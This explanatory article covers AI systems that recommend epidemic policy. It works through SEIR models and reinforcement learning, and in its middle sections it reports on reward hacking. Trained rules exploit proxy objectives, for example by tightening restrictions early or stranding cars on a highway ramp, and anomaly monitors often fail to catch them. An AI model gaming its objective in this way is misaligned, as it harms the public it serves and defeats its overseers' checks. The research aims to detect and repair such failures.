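# Risks of AI-driven policy recommendations in public health and emergency management

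## How does AI come to recommend health and emergency policy?

In an epidemic or disaster, governments must quickly decide whether to close schools, how to share out vaccines or where to send relief supplies. Epidemiologists and emergency planners have used computer models to inform such decisions for decades. Artificial intelligence (AI) now adds software that learns from data, searches possible responses and, most recently, writes the advice itself. In *The power of artificial intelligence for managing pandemics*, McKee, Rosenbacke and Stuckler (2024) list uses that include spotting outbreaks, allocating scarce supplies, comparing lockdowns in simulation and drafting public messages. They note that AI played a limited part when COVID-19 arrived in 2020 and has advanced rapidly since.

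An AI-driven policy recommendation is an output of an AI system that names an action for officials to take. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US national public health agency, defines AI, as federal law does, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". People have to set those objectives, and the advice depends on them as much as on the data.

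### From data to decision

A policy decision usually develops in stages: surveillance data, an estimate of the outbreak's current state, a forecast, a comparison of possible actions, a recommendation, and finally an official's choice. In *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19*, Iannucci, Barmpounakis and colleagues (2025) built a system that covers every stage except the official's choice and tested it on England's COVID-19 data.

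Its only data are the daily numbers of COVID-19 patients in intensive care units (ICUs), which many countries report consistently even where testing is poor. Other organisations use AI at this stage to monitor a wider range of sources. On 30 December 2019, ProMED, a mailing list curated by hand, passed on chatter from the Chinese site Weibo about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan. The World Health Organization (WHO) now runs Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), in which AI scans thousands of public sources a day for similar signals, according to a WHO release that allAfrica carried in October 2026.

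ICU counts reflect earlier infections, so the system has to infer how many people are infectious today. It keeps many candidate epidemics, each with its own assumed transmission rate and number of infected people. When a new count arrives, the system gives more weight to the candidates that predicted it well and less to the rest. This is Bayesian statistics, and whether it counts as AI is partly a matter of labelling. *The reproduction number of COVID-19 and its correlation with public health interventions* (Linka, Peirlinck and Kuhl, 2020) describes a related method as machine learning.

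Running the weighted candidates forward gives a forecast with a range. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a Google system that writes forecasting programs. In its tests, 14 strategies outperformed a strong standard, the official ensemble of the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a CDC-coordinated effort that pools many teams' predictions of hospital admissions. One of the 14 was a copy of an existing team's model, and the comparison covered only three forecast dates, though it included 52 US jurisdictions.

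Iannucci and colleagues' system then compares four levels of restriction, from minimal to very strong. It scores each simulated future on the load on intensive care and the social and economic harm from the restrictions, and selects a level every ten days. In the trial, each selection took effect automatically over 300 simulated days, and the ICU burden was substantially lower than under the measures England actually took. Iannucci and colleagues simulated these outcomes with their own epidemic model, fitted to the whole record, so the estimated reduction depends on that model being right.

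Governments normally keep people between the model and the decision. In the workshop report *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, Marc Baguelin of Imperial College London explains that a British modelling group, SPI-M-O, reports to the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, which advises the government, and that SPI-M-O itself neither makes nor suggests policy decisions. Software that outputs a recommendation goes further than these modellers do.

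### The SEIR model and the reproduction number

The epidemic model inside Iannucci and colleagues' system extends the SEIR model, which moves people through four states. Susceptible people can catch the disease. Exposed people have caught it but cannot yet pass it on, infectious people can, and recovered people have left the chain of transmission. (In the basic version, as Grimm, Mengel and Schmidt (2021), in *Extensions of the SEIR model for the analysis of tailored social distancing*, point out, "recovered" includes the dead.) Four equations give the daily rate of change of each group:

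dS/dt = −βSI/N

dE/dt = βSI/N − σE

dI/dt = σE − γI

dR/dt = γI

N is the total population. The contact rate β is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. The average time between catching the disease and becoming infectious is 1/σ, and the average infectious period is 1/γ. Linka and colleagues set these at 2.5 and 6.5 days for COVID-19. New infections depend on S multiplied by I, so an epidemic accelerates as the number of infectious people grows and slows as susceptible people run out.

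The reproduction number is the average number of people one infected person infects. Its value at the start of an outbreak is called the basic reproduction number and equals β/γ, the contact rate times the infectious period. The effective reproduction number is its value later, after immunity and public measures have changed it. The outbreak grows when the reproduction number is above 1 and dies out when it is below 1.

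A non-pharmaceutical intervention (NPI) is a measure against spread other than a drug or vaccine, such as masking, school closure or a stay-at-home order. In the equations it appears as a smaller β. If a measure removes a share c of contacts, and the remaining contacts are no riskier than average, the reproduction number falls to (1 − c) times its old value. Take a disease with a reproduction number of 2.5 and 1,000 people infected at the start. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, the numbers run as follows:

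| Cut in contacts | Reproduction number | New infections in the fifth round of transmission |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | about 97,700 |
| 50% | 1.25 | about 3,050 |
| 70% | 0.75 | about 240 |

Halving contacts greatly slows the epidemic but does not stop it. If the measure stayed in place to the end, the SEIR equations imply that about 37% of the population would eventually catch the disease, against 89% with no measure. A 60% cut lowers the reproduction number to 1 (2.5 × 0.4), the threshold below which infections decline. A 70% cut ends the outbreak but leaves almost everyone susceptible, so if officials lift the measure while some infection remains, the reproduction number returns to nearly 2.5.

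Real measures can leave the reproduction number close to 1, the threshold below which an epidemic shrinks. *Differential impact of non-pharmaceutical public health interventions on COVID-19 epidemics*, which covers the 50 US states in early 2020, associates stay-at-home orders with a 51% fall in the reproduction number (95% interval 46 to 57%) and mask wearing with a fall of about 29% (15 to 42%). Starting from 2.5, a stay-at-home order alone would leave about 1.2. Adding masks would bring it to 0.87, assuming that the two effects multiply. At the weak end of both ranges, however, the result is 1.15, and the epidemic keeps growing. Linka and colleagues also found that, across the European Union in spring 2020, the reproduction number fell an average of 17 days after people's movement did. A system that reconsiders its advice every ten days may therefore have to issue new advice before the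 effect of its previous advice is visible in the data.

### Forecasts, scenarios and recommendations

The table above contains no forecast. A forecast states what is expected to happen, with a probability or range, while a scenario states what would happen if certain assumptions held. *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* (Runge, Shea and colleagues, 2024) calls the first unconditional prediction and the second conditional prediction. Forecasters also have to make assumptions about public behaviour and government measures, but they include their uncertainty about these in a single probability distribution. Scenario modellers keep the assumptions separate so that readers can compare them, and usually do not estimate how likely each one is. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* explains that forecasts tend to cover short periods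 because behaviour and new virus variants become very hard to predict further ahead.

A system that forecasts well is not necessarily good at comparing actions. Governments tighten restrictions when infections rise, so past data show strict measures alongside high infection. A program that learns only to extend this pattern may badly misjudge the effect of a new measure. Memon, Su and colleagues (2026) write in *EpiWorld* that most forecasting models estimate what is likely and were never designed to estimate what would happen under a different intervention.

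A recommendation requires a goal as well as a prediction. In Memon and colleagues' notation, the prediction step gives the probability of tomorrow's state from today's state and action, and includes no goal. The recommendation step searches for the decision rule (the mapping from situation to action) that maximises the expected value of an objective J, which depends on a stated goal g, such as fewer hospital admissions, a lower peak or an equity constraint.

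In the small example, too, officials can agree on every number in the table and still choose different policies because their goals differ. One who wants the fewest infections will prefer a 70% cut to a 50% cut, and a 90% cut to either. One who wants the mildest measure that stops growth will choose a cut just over 60%, and one who only needs to keep hospitals within capacity might accept 50%.

The list of actions also depends on who is making the decision. Runge and colleagues separate interventions, which the decision maker controls, from uncertainties, which the decision maker does not. They observe that a CDC vaccine recommendation is an intervention for CDC but an uncertainty for a hospital.

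### Four kinds of tool

The simplest tools are fixed scoring formulas, in which people choose the inputs and weights in advance and the computer only does the arithmetic. For instance, the Oxford stringency index combines a government's non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) into one number, and the US Social Vulnerability Index identifies populations at particular risk. These formulas are easy to inspect but do not adapt when circumstances change.

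A mechanistic simulator calculates the course of an outbreak from stated causes. The SEIR equations are a small example. Iannucci and colleagues use 14 compartments to include vaccination and intensive care, and Grimm and colleagues divide the population into groups that differ in contacts, severity of illness and compliance. Agent-based simulators represent individual people meeting at particular places. These simulators can produce recommendations only once someone specifies a goal. Grimm and colleagues' simulations for Germany show sharp trade-offs between keeping deaths low, avoiding hospital overload and ending the epidemic quickly, and the equations cannot determine which matters most. In October 2025, WHO also announced a prototype simulator in which policymakers can test interventions (WHO Hub for Pandemic and Epidemic Intelligence, *Launch of EIOS v.2 and the Pandemic Simulator Prototype*,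 2025).

Reinforcement learning automates the search for an action. A program plays the health authority inside a simulator, tries actions, receives a score and gradually shifts towards actions that raise the score over time. Iannucci and colleagues use a version called Q-learning, which keeps a table with one value, Q, for each pair of situation and action. The situation g is a band of ICU occupancy and the action a is a level of restriction. After each simulated step the program makes a small correction:

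new Q(g, a) = old Q(g, a) + α × [r + δ × (best Q in the next situation) − old Q(g, a)]

Here r is the immediate score, δ discounts future scores and α sets the size of the correction. After many simulated epidemics, the program picks the action with the highest value for the current band. Iannucci and colleagues also offer a simpler rule that ties restrictions to ICU thresholds, for officials who prefer transparency to the best possible score.

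People design the score that a reinforcement learning program uses as its objective. *Empowering Epidemic Response* (Liu, Liu and Liu, 2026) reviews 19 studies of reinforcement learning for epidemic control. One of these studies uses a weighted sum of penalties for lockdown days, infections and deaths, with weights of 1.0, 1.0 and 2.5, respectively. A program can score well on its objective while defeating the purpose behind it, which researchers call reward hacking.

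Training nearly always takes place in a simulator because learning by live experiment on a population is infeasible and unethical, as *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL* (2025) notes. Most of this work has not been used outside simulation. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation policies* (2020), an early agent-based study, states that no real community had adopted its learned rules. One exception in Liu and colleagues' review is Eva, a system that Greece used at 40 border entry points to decide which travellers to test. Eva's decisions were much narrower than whether to impose a lockdown, and each test result gave it prompt feedback.

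Language models, which learn from large amounts of text, can read guidelines and write a reasoned proposal, but on their own they lack a numerical model of how infection spreads. Memon and colleagues try to add one. In their system, fixed rules first exclude inadmissible actions, and standard formulas summarise transmission and severity. A language model then proposes an intervention with its reasons, a learned simulator predicts the consequences, and the system stores lessons from the result for later use. In tests on past COVID-19 and influenza data, the system reduced estimated cumulative hospital admissions by about 16% on average across six language models, and by 59% in the best case. As with the English trial, these figures are model-based estimates of what would have happened if the recommendations had been followed. Memon and colleagues intend the output as decision support, subject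 to expert approval. *Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants* (2026) applies the idea to travel between regions. It uses several agents, each a language model that repeatedly receives information and acts on it. The agents exchange information and jointly adjust how much movement to allow.

### Who uses AI now

Agencies have adopted AI widely, though mostly for tasks much less consequential than recommending a lockdown. CDC counted 103 AI uses at the end of 2025, about double the 50 that Rogers's *Considerations for GenAI Adoption* reports for fiscal 2024. FedScoop's *CDC releases AI strategy, guidance with eye toward ‘agentic’ uses* reports that almost 10% were agentic, meaning the software carries out multi-step tasks by itself. One such tool reviews literature, data and policy documents to inform decisions. CDC's *Considerations for Agentic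 Research in Public Health* stresses human oversight of tools like this.

Only 5% of US local health departments reported using AI in 2024, and 84% had no plans to start within a year, according to the national association's survey as reported in TechTarget's *CHAI launches AI adoption support for public health agencies*. By February 2026, 83% of the Ohio health districts that answered a survey had known AI use, but only 28% had a written AI policy (Schott and Warner, 2026, *AI Adoption in Ohio’s Local Health Districts*). The two surveys do not measure quite the same thing, since Ohio is one state, about half of its districts replied, and "known use" can mean an employee with a free chatbot, but the 2024 figure is no longer a safe guide to current use.

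ASTHO's *The State of AI in Public Health* (2026) reports that about 30% of state and territorial agencies use AI for administration and 14% for surveillance, anomaly detection or predictive modelling, while about a third do not use it at all. Internationally, the largest deployment is probably EIOS, which more than 125 WHO member states and 30 organisations use for detection.

### Extreme and harmful recommendations

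A recommendation is extreme when it lies at the limit of the available actions. In Iannucci and colleagues' system, both "very strong" and "minimal" restrictions are extreme, because they are the most and the least the system can recommend. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL* notes that many reinforcement learning studies let the program choose only whether a lockdown is on or off. By this definition, every possible recommendation in those studies is extreme.

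A recommendation is harmful when it is worse than a feasible alternative by a stated standard. The standard must be explicit because a long school closure may look good judged by infections and bad judged by lost education. Almost any advice looks poor compared with a plan nobody could carry out, so the alternative must be feasible. For example, Grimm and colleagues found that protecting vulnerable groups with no other measures would require unrealistically strict isolation.

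Neither property implies the other. When a disease is deadly and spreads fast, the strictest option on the list may be better than every alternative by any standard the government cares about. In the worked example, the moderate-looking 50% cut in contacts is the harmful choice if a 70% cut is feasible and the standard is total infections, because it imposes months of restriction and still lets the epidemic grow.

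## How can a reasonable goal produce an extreme recommendation?

A program that searches for the best plan ranks plans only by their score on its objective. If the score leaves something out, and using more of it improves the score even slightly, the top-ranked plan will use as much of it as the options allow.

Take three invented plans for an epidemic, where a region-week means one region closed for one week:

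| Plan | Deaths | Region-weeks of closure |
|---|---|---|
| No measures | 5,000 | 0 |
| Moderate measures | 1,200 | 40 |
| Near-total closure | 300 | 200 |

A program that minimises deaths selects near-total closure. The goal is reasonable, and the program pursues it correctly. But moderate measures avert 95 deaths for each region-week of closure, while going from moderate measures to near-total closure averts fewer than six for each additional region-week. The program cannot take this difference into account because closure is not part of its score. Adding options can therefore make its recommendation more extreme. If planners added a fourth plan with 299 deaths and 400 region-weeks of closure, the program would select it, doubling the closure to avert one more death.

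Planners could instead add closure to the score, so that the program minimises deaths + w × region-weeks of closure. The weight w is the number of deaths that one region-week counts for, so choosing it means weighing lives against restrictions. Among the three original plans, near-total closure scores best if w is below about 5.6, moderate measures if it is between 5.6 and 95, and doing nothing if it is above 95. Planners could therefore get the weight wrong by a factor of ten and still receive the same advice, but leaving closure out altogether sets w to zero and produces the extreme plan. Leaving out deaths is just as dangerous, because a program that minimises only closure recommends no measures, which results in 5,000 deaths.

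Leaving a quantity out of the score can lead to an extreme recommendation only if that quantity trades off against something the score counts, and nothing else in the score limits how far the trade goes. If closing parks had no effect on deaths, for instance, a program that counted only deaths would give the same score to closing them and keeping them open.

A proxy objective is a measurable score that stands in for the true objective, which is what people want. Despite its name, reward hacking requires no deceit or malfunction, and the program that recommends near-total closure is pursuing the proxy objective its designers gave it.

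### A simulated town with five levels of restriction

Several research groups have studied this problem in the same simulated epidemic. Varun Kompella and colleagues, at Sony AI and the University of Texas at Austin, built the simulator for *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation policies*. The agent-based simulator follows 1,000 simulated residents hour by hour as they move between homes, offices, a school, shops, hair salons and a hospital with room for ten patients. Without masks or hygiene rules, each contact with an infectious person carries an average infection risk of about 3%, so a susceptible person who has ten such contacts in a day has about a 26% chance of infection. Once someone is infected, the illness follows an extended version of the SEIR model.

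The program acts as the government in the simulation. At the end of each day it receives test results and hospital numbers, but not the true number of infections. It then moves restrictions up one stage, down one stage or leaves them unchanged. The last column of the table below gives the daily penalty for each stage in the program's objective.

| Stage | Restrictions | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|
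| 0 | None | 0 |
| 1 | Sick people stay home; better hygiene; gatherings of at most 50 | 0.013 |
| 2 | As stage 1, plus masks, 30% fewer contacts, gatherings of at most 25; schools and hair salons shut | 0.035 |
| 3 | As stage 2, but 50% fewer contacts and no gatherings | 0.065 |
| 4 | As stage 3, but 70% fewer contacts; offices and retail shops also shut | 0.100 |

The full objective, which the program tries to maximise, is:

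daily score = −0.4 × max((n − C)/C, 0) − 0.1 × (stage/4)^1.5 − 0.02 × |change in stage|

Here n is the number of patients in critical condition and C is the hospital's capacity. The first term is zero until the hospital is full. After that, each extra patient adds a penalty of 0.04 a day, so a day of stage 4 (0.1) is better than a day with three patients without a bed (0.12). The last term discourages frequent changes. The formula has no term for deaths or infections, and a critically ill patient adds no penalty as long as a bed is free. This omission may matter little in practice, because a government can keep the hospital below capacity only by holding infections down. Kompella and colleagues call their scale for the stages arbitrary and expect real policymakers to replace it with actual economic costs.

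After about a million training steps, the learned decision rule outperformed the best hand-written rule on every measure Kompella and colleagues compared across 30 simulated epidemics. The hand-written rule went straight to stage 4 once ten people were infected, stayed there for 30 days and then stepped down one stage every ten days. The learned rule adjusted to the state of the outbreak and stayed at stage 2 before reopening schools. Around day 40, it briefly switched back and forth between stages 3 and 4. To reduce this switching, the researchers tried limiting it to one action every three days, which worked well, and one a week, which lowered the score slightly.

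This advice was not extreme, because the objective counted both hospital overload and restrictions. Leaving stage 4 would never have improved the score if the objective had omitted its two restriction terms, and the best rule without the hospital term would have been to stay at stage 0 throughout.

### What happened when the objective omitted political cost

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), an early systematic study of reward hacking, used the simulator with population characteristics and infection dynamics based on data from Austin, Texas. The program again had three actions (increase, decrease or maintain restrictions) and five stages. The true objective balanced health, economic and political costs. The political cost represents the public anger a government risks by imposing restrictions while visible signs of the epidemic, such as intensive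 care use, are still low.

They then wrote two faulty versions of this objective. One kept all three costs but gave health too little weight. The other dropped political cost and counted only infections and the severity of social distancing. They trained decision rules on each faulty objective and measured how well those rules did on the true one. They repeated this using neural networks with different numbers of adjustable parameters. A network with more parameters can usually represent finer distinctions between situations, so training can search a wider range of rules.

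Underweighting health caused no misalignment, since performance on the true objective did not fall as the networks grew. Omitting political cost did cause misalignment, with larger networks scoring better on the faulty objective and worse on the true one. At a certain size, the learned rule's behaviour changed and its score on the true objective dropped sharply. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition and point out that extrapolating from smaller models would not have predicted it.

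The three-plan example suggests why the two faults had such different effects. A wrong weight can leave the best plan unchanged if it stays within a certain range, whereas an omission leaves nothing in the objective to limit how far a plan goes in one direction. But a wrong weight can also cause misalignment, as it did in a highway simulation in the same study that penalised lane changes too lightly. Pan and colleagues tested nine faulty objectives across four problems. Five led to misalignment, and four of those five involved a sudden change.

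Giving the program more accurate information about the epidemic did not help either. When Pan and colleagues raised the rate of random testing in the population, the score on the faulty objective stayed about the same and the true score fell slightly. Checking whether the faulty objective correlates with the true one would not have been a reliable safeguard. In most of the cases they examined, reward hacking occurred even though the two scores had a strong positive correlation.

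### Was the larger network's advice worse?

The behaviour behind the sudden drop is less alarming than the phrase "reward hacking" suggests. The larger network tightened restrictions earlier than the smaller one, which kept both average intensive care use and average restrictions low. On both health and the economy, it did what most epidemiologists would want. The rule counts as misaligned only because Pan and colleagues included political cost in the true objective but not in the proxy. If they had left it out of both, the two objectives would have been identical.

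The political term is defensible. Pan and colleagues cite work on the political economy of COVID-19 to argue that restrictions without clear signs of infection may provoke unrest, and a government that loses public cooperation early may not get it back. However, in Kompella and colleagues' experiments, residents follow the rules with a fixed probability of 99% in each hour, whatever the government has done. Unrest would not weaken the restrictions in such a model, so the political cost exists only as a number in the score. Early action is also defensible, because restrictions take weeks to show their effect and a government that waits for hospitals to fill will act too late.

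Later work confirms that whether an objective counts as a faulty proxy depends on which objective the researchers label as true. Pan and colleagues also ran an insulin-dosing simulation, in which the proxy was the patient's health and the true objective was the cost of treatment. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reverses these roles in the same kind of simulation, making health the true objective and cost the faulty proxy. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) takes two of Pan and colleagues' objectives for the pandemic simulator and treats each in turn as what people really want. One trades restrictions off against infections, and the other favours strict, steady restrictions even when infection rates are low.

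Accounts of the misaligned behaviour also differ. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, trained a rule with the same omission and report that it keeps restrictions high even when infection rates are low. This differs from early tightening followed by low average restrictions, and many people would consider it excessive even without considering politics. Differences in training may explain the discrepancy. Either way, omitting political cost does not always produce the same behaviour, and some of the resulting rules are easier to defend than others.

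The pandemic experiment is therefore good evidence for the mechanism, because the program neglected the factor that its objective left out, and did so more thoroughly when it had a larger network. It is much weaker evidence that such a program would harm the public. The highway simulation shows a harm that is hard to dispute. Pan and colleagues replaced the goal of short commutes with high average speed. Small networks learned to merge cars onto the highway with a slight slowdown. Larger ones kept the highway fast by stopping cars on the ramp, which stranded everyone waiting to join.

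### Spotting a bad decision rule

An agency without access to the true objective might still notice that a decision rule is behaving oddly. Pan and colleagues tested this with a benchmark called Polynomaly. A monitor receives a trusted rule, which people have checked and found acceptable though not optimal, and must classify a new rule as acceptable or problematic.

The benchmark contains 13 rules for the pandemic, 6 of which are problematic. One of the researchers labelled the rules by comparing their true scores, leaving out ambiguous cases. The detectors run each new rule in the simulator. At every step, they compare the probabilities the new rule gives to tightening, holding and relaxing with those the trusted rule would give in the same situation. Two detectors average this difference over the whole run, each using a different measure of distance. The third uses the gap between the largest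 and smallest differences.

Pan and colleagues report each detector's AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen problematic rule a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would score 50%. Since 6 problematic and 7 acceptable rules make 42 possible pairs, each percentage can also be read as the number of pairs out of 42 that the detector ranked correctly.

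| Detector | AUROC | Pairs in the right order, out of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Average Jensen–Shannon divergence | 45.2% | 19 |
| Average Hellinger distance | 59.5% | 25 |
| Range of Hellinger distance | 88.1% | 37 |

The averages did about as well as guessing. The range did well, perhaps because a rule that tightens too early may behave like the trusted rule on most days and differ sharply on a few. But with only 13 rules, moving a single pair changes the result by more than two percentage points. The same detector scored only 57.1% on one of the highway tasks, and every detector fell below 60% on at least one task, so an agency would not know in advance which one to use. More fundamentally, these detectors measure how much a rule differs from the trusted one, and a much better rule will also differ.

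### Staying close to a trusted rule

Laidlaw and colleagues use a trusted rule during training, rather than afterwards to catch bad rules. They start from the observation that a designer writing a proxy imagines normal behaviour and picks a measure that works under those conditions. Average speed is a sensible measure of traffic flow as long as drivers behave like human drivers, who rarely park on a ramp indefinitely. Problems arise when training leads the program into situations the designer didn't imagine.

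Their definition of reward hacking uses r, the correlation between the proxy score and the true score over the situations and actions that occur under the trusted rule. A measure counts as a proxy only if r is above zero, which excludes scores that were never related to the goal. Reward hacking occurs when a rule optimised for such a proxy does worse on the true objective than the trusted rule does. A mediocre result that at least matches the trusted rule is therefore not reward hacking.

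The remedy is to penalise the program for spending its time in situations that the trusted rule seldom visits. Training maximises:

proxy score − λ × √χ²

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how differently the two rules divide their time among situations. If the new rule spends a share p of its time in some situation and the trusted rule spends a share q, that situation adds (p − q)²/q to χ². For example, suppose the trusted rule has strict restrictions in force on 10% of days and the new rule has them on 50%. Counting only strict and non-strict days, χ² is about 1.8. If the trusted rule has them on only 1% of days, χ² rises to about 24. The penalty is therefore very large when the new rule spends much more time in situations that are rare under the trusted rule. In the theory, the strength of the penalty, λ, equals σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the spread of proxy scores under the trusted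 rule. It is zero for a perfect proxy (r = 1) and increases as the proxy gets weaker.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the gain in proxy score outweighs the penalty, the true score must also have improved. The proof requires that the new rule enter only situations that the trusted rule also enters, and it does not guarantee that training can find such an improvement.

A simpler approach, common in chatbot training, penalises unfamiliar actions rather than unfamiliar situations. This can fail when decisions build on each other. In the insulin simulation, a rule that usually gave only slightly less insulin than the trusted rule led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Similarly, a slightly different chance of relaxing restrictions each day could lead to a very different epidemic.

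In the pandemic test, the trusted rule imitates a mix of hand-written strategies and ones that governments used during COVID-19. The proxy again omits political cost. The results below are scores on the true objective, and scores closer to zero are better. Scores for the trained rules are medians over five training runs.

| Decision rule | True score |
|---|---|
| Trusted rule | −12.26 |
| Proxy objective, no penalty | −29.57 |
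| Proxy objective, best penalty on unfamiliar actions | −12.20 |
| Proxy objective, best penalty on unfamiliar situations | −10.24 |
| True objective | −2.65 |

Training on the proxy alone did far worse than the trusted rule. Penalising unfamiliar actions only matched the rule. Penalising unfamiliar situations did better than the rule, but closed only about a fifth of the gap between it and training on the true objective. A limited gain would be expected from a method that keeps the program close to existing practice.

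The improvement also depended on choosing the right penalty. The best result came from a variant that uses another formula, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, to measure the difference between the rules. With that formula, one penalty strength produced a median of −58.08, worse than no penalty, and doubling the strength produced −10.60. The chi-squared version was less sensitive to penalty strength. Laidlaw and colleagues report the strength that did best on the true objective, but an agency with only a proxy could not calculate that objective and so could not choose the strength this way. The researchers also adjusted the training settings to ensure that reward hacking would occur without a penalty. That is a sensible way to test a remedy, but the −29.57 is therefore not an estimate of how badly an ordinary system would perform.

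The method's main assumption is that a trusted rule exists. A health agency may have decades of practice to draw on for seasonal influenza, but for a new disease it may have only plans written for another disease. A program that stays close to those plans will repeat their mistakes. The proxy must also correlate with the true objective under the trusted rule, and estimating that correlation requires some knowledge of the true objective.

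*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) presents a method for relying less on any single proxy. It considers every possible true objective that has the assumed correlation with the proxy, and trains the program to do as well as possible under the worst of them. Across five test problems, including the pandemic simulator, the resulting rules had better worst-case scores than those from Laidlaw and colleagues' method. In one version, the true objective has to be a weighted sum of known features, so designers can inspect the worst case and see which features the rule is vulnerable to. This could help officials who need to know how a plan might fail. But the method still needs a trusted rule and an assumed value for r, and designers must know the relevant features in advance, so a feature nobody thinks of, such as political cost,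 will be left out.

### Repairing the objective

The alternative is to correct the objective itself. Designers usually do this by hand. They train a program, notice something undesirable, edit the score and train again. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues automate this process with preference-based reward repair, a method they published in 2025 and revised in 2026.

The method begins with a proxy objective and a reference rule. The program trains on the proxy, and the simulator then produces complete epidemics under both the newly trained rule and the reference rule. A judge looks at pairs of epidemics, one from each rule, and says which outcome is better. From these answers a neural network learns a correction, and the next round of training uses the sum:

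repaired objective = original proxy + learned correction

Many corrections could explain the same answers, so the method favours small, targeted ones. It keeps the correction close to zero for pairs that the original proxy already ranked correctly. Where the proxy ranked a pair wrongly, the method lowers the score of the rejected epidemic rather than raising the score of the preferred one. This suits proxies that score bad behaviour too highly, such as one that ignores the political damage from a lockdown. Without these constraints, the program tended to overvalue whatever the reference rule did.

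In the pandemic simulator, rules trained on the repaired objective did better than the reference rule and nearly matched rules trained on the true objective. After two rounds of repair, they did much better than all the alternatives Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried, including Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty and learning an objective from scratch. The repair also worked for a proxy that counted critical cases at one-twentieth of their proper weight, so it can correct wrong weights as well as omissions.

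Unlike the penalty method, repair does not need a good reference rule. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced the reference rule with a randomly initialised network, and performance hardly changed. The reference only has to provide a useful contrast. But the original proxy must contain some information about the goal. In a small grid-world test, starting from a random objective did not produce good results.

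Above all, the method needs a judge who knows the true objective. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a formula that generated answers from that objective, with some random noise, because collecting so many from experts would have been prohibitively expensive. Each round in the pandemic simulator compared each of 79 epidemics from one rule with each of 79 from the other, for a total of 6,241 comparisons. At one minute each, a single round would take one expert 104 hours. Human judges would also disagree for reasons that random noise does not capture. An official worried about unrest and one worried about hospital beds may rank the same two epidemics in opposite orders, so the correction would depend on whom the agency asked.

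A language model asked to write an objective from a description of the goal may not capture that goal accurately. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill gave Google's Gemini 3 descriptions of varying detail, then measured how closely each resulting objective's ranking of 500 simulated runs matched the true objective's ranking, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. For the pandemic objective that favours strict, steady restrictions, a description of the kind a careful official might write led to a score of 0.68. A much more detailed description, written by another language model with access to the true formula, led to 0.58. For the objective that trades restrictions off against infections, even the detailed description did not produce a well-aligned result.

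Their own method has a language model first propose a short list of things to measure, such as critical cases and the severity of restrictions. It then asks a judge to choose between imagined outcomes, such as fewer critical cases under a long lockdown or more cases under looser rules, and uses the answers to calculate a weight for each measure. When a language model acted as the judge, using the detailed description, agreement on the objective that balances restrictions against infections reached only 0.32. That was better than asking for the formula directly, but far from reliable.

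People who build these systems for epidemics know about this difficulty. Iannucci and colleagues derived the objective for their English trial from simulations and discussions with experts. They made the penalty for a restriction depend on how long it has lasted, and they let policymakers change the whole formula because social losses and preferences are inherently hard to quantify. Officials might find it more natural to supply those numbers by comparing outcomes than by editing a formula. But Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill have not yet tested their method with human judges, and they consider it an open question whether people can reason sensibly about imagined epidemics that may not be physically possible.

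## Which value judgements does a recommendation contain?

The weight that planners give to a week of closure is a value judgement expressed as a number. Other value judgements are harder to spot because they look like technical choices. Someone has to decide which outcomes to count, how to weigh them against each other, how far ahead to look, whose gains and losses matter, and how much evidence to demand before acting. A simple formula requires these decisions as much as a reinforcement learning program does. *Ethical frameworks should be applied to computational modelling of infectious disease interventions* (Zachreson, Savulescu and colleagues, 2024) argues that epidemic models already imply a set of priorities, and that modellers should learn to make them explicit.

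### Choices inside a vaccine model

In spring 2021, officials in British Columbia had to decide whether to keep giving front-line workers the AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine, which could cause VITT, a rare clotting disorder that can be fatal. Modellers compared the expected deaths from COVID-19 and VITT if the workers received the vaccine immediately with the expected deaths if they waited. They used a conventional epidemiological model with no machine learning. *Value judgments in a COVID-19 vaccination model* (Harvard, Winsberg and colleagues, 2021), co-written by one of the modellers, examines that model for value judgements.

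The first judgement was about what to include in the model. It covered infections, hospital admissions, deaths, Long Covid and VITT, but left out costs and the vaccine's non-fatal side effects. It distinguished people by age, sex and front-line status, but not by race, income or household size, so it could not show whether vaccinating poorer neighbourhoods first would have saved more lives. Modellers often omit such factors because the data are poor. They could instead use the poor data with a warning, or decline to build a model they consider too incomplete, and choosing among these options is partly an ethical decision.

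The modellers also had to choose which risk estimates to use. The European Medicines Agency put the risk of VITT at 1 in 153,000, with a 21% chance of death, or about 1.4 deaths per million people vaccinated. Canada's immunisation committee put it at 1 in 100,000, with a 40% chance of death, or 4 deaths per million. The modellers ran both estimates, but a reader who feared that the true risk was 1 in 50,000 would not find that case in their results. Harvard and colleagues suggest that modellers could instead calculate the level of risk at which waiting becomes the better choice, so that readers can decide for themselves how cautious to be.

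### Putting a price on the three plans

Cost-benefit analysis makes the weights explicit by converting every outcome into money. In the invented example of the three plans, suppose that closing one region for a week costs £20 million. Moving from moderate measures to near-total closure averts 900 more deaths and takes 160 more region-weeks, which cost £3.2 billion. The best plan then depends on the value of averting a death:

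| Value per death averted | Benefit of averting 900 deaths | Extra cost | Best of the three plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5 million | £4.5 billion | £3.2 billion | Near-total closure |
| £240,000 | £216 million | £3.2 billion | Moderate measures |

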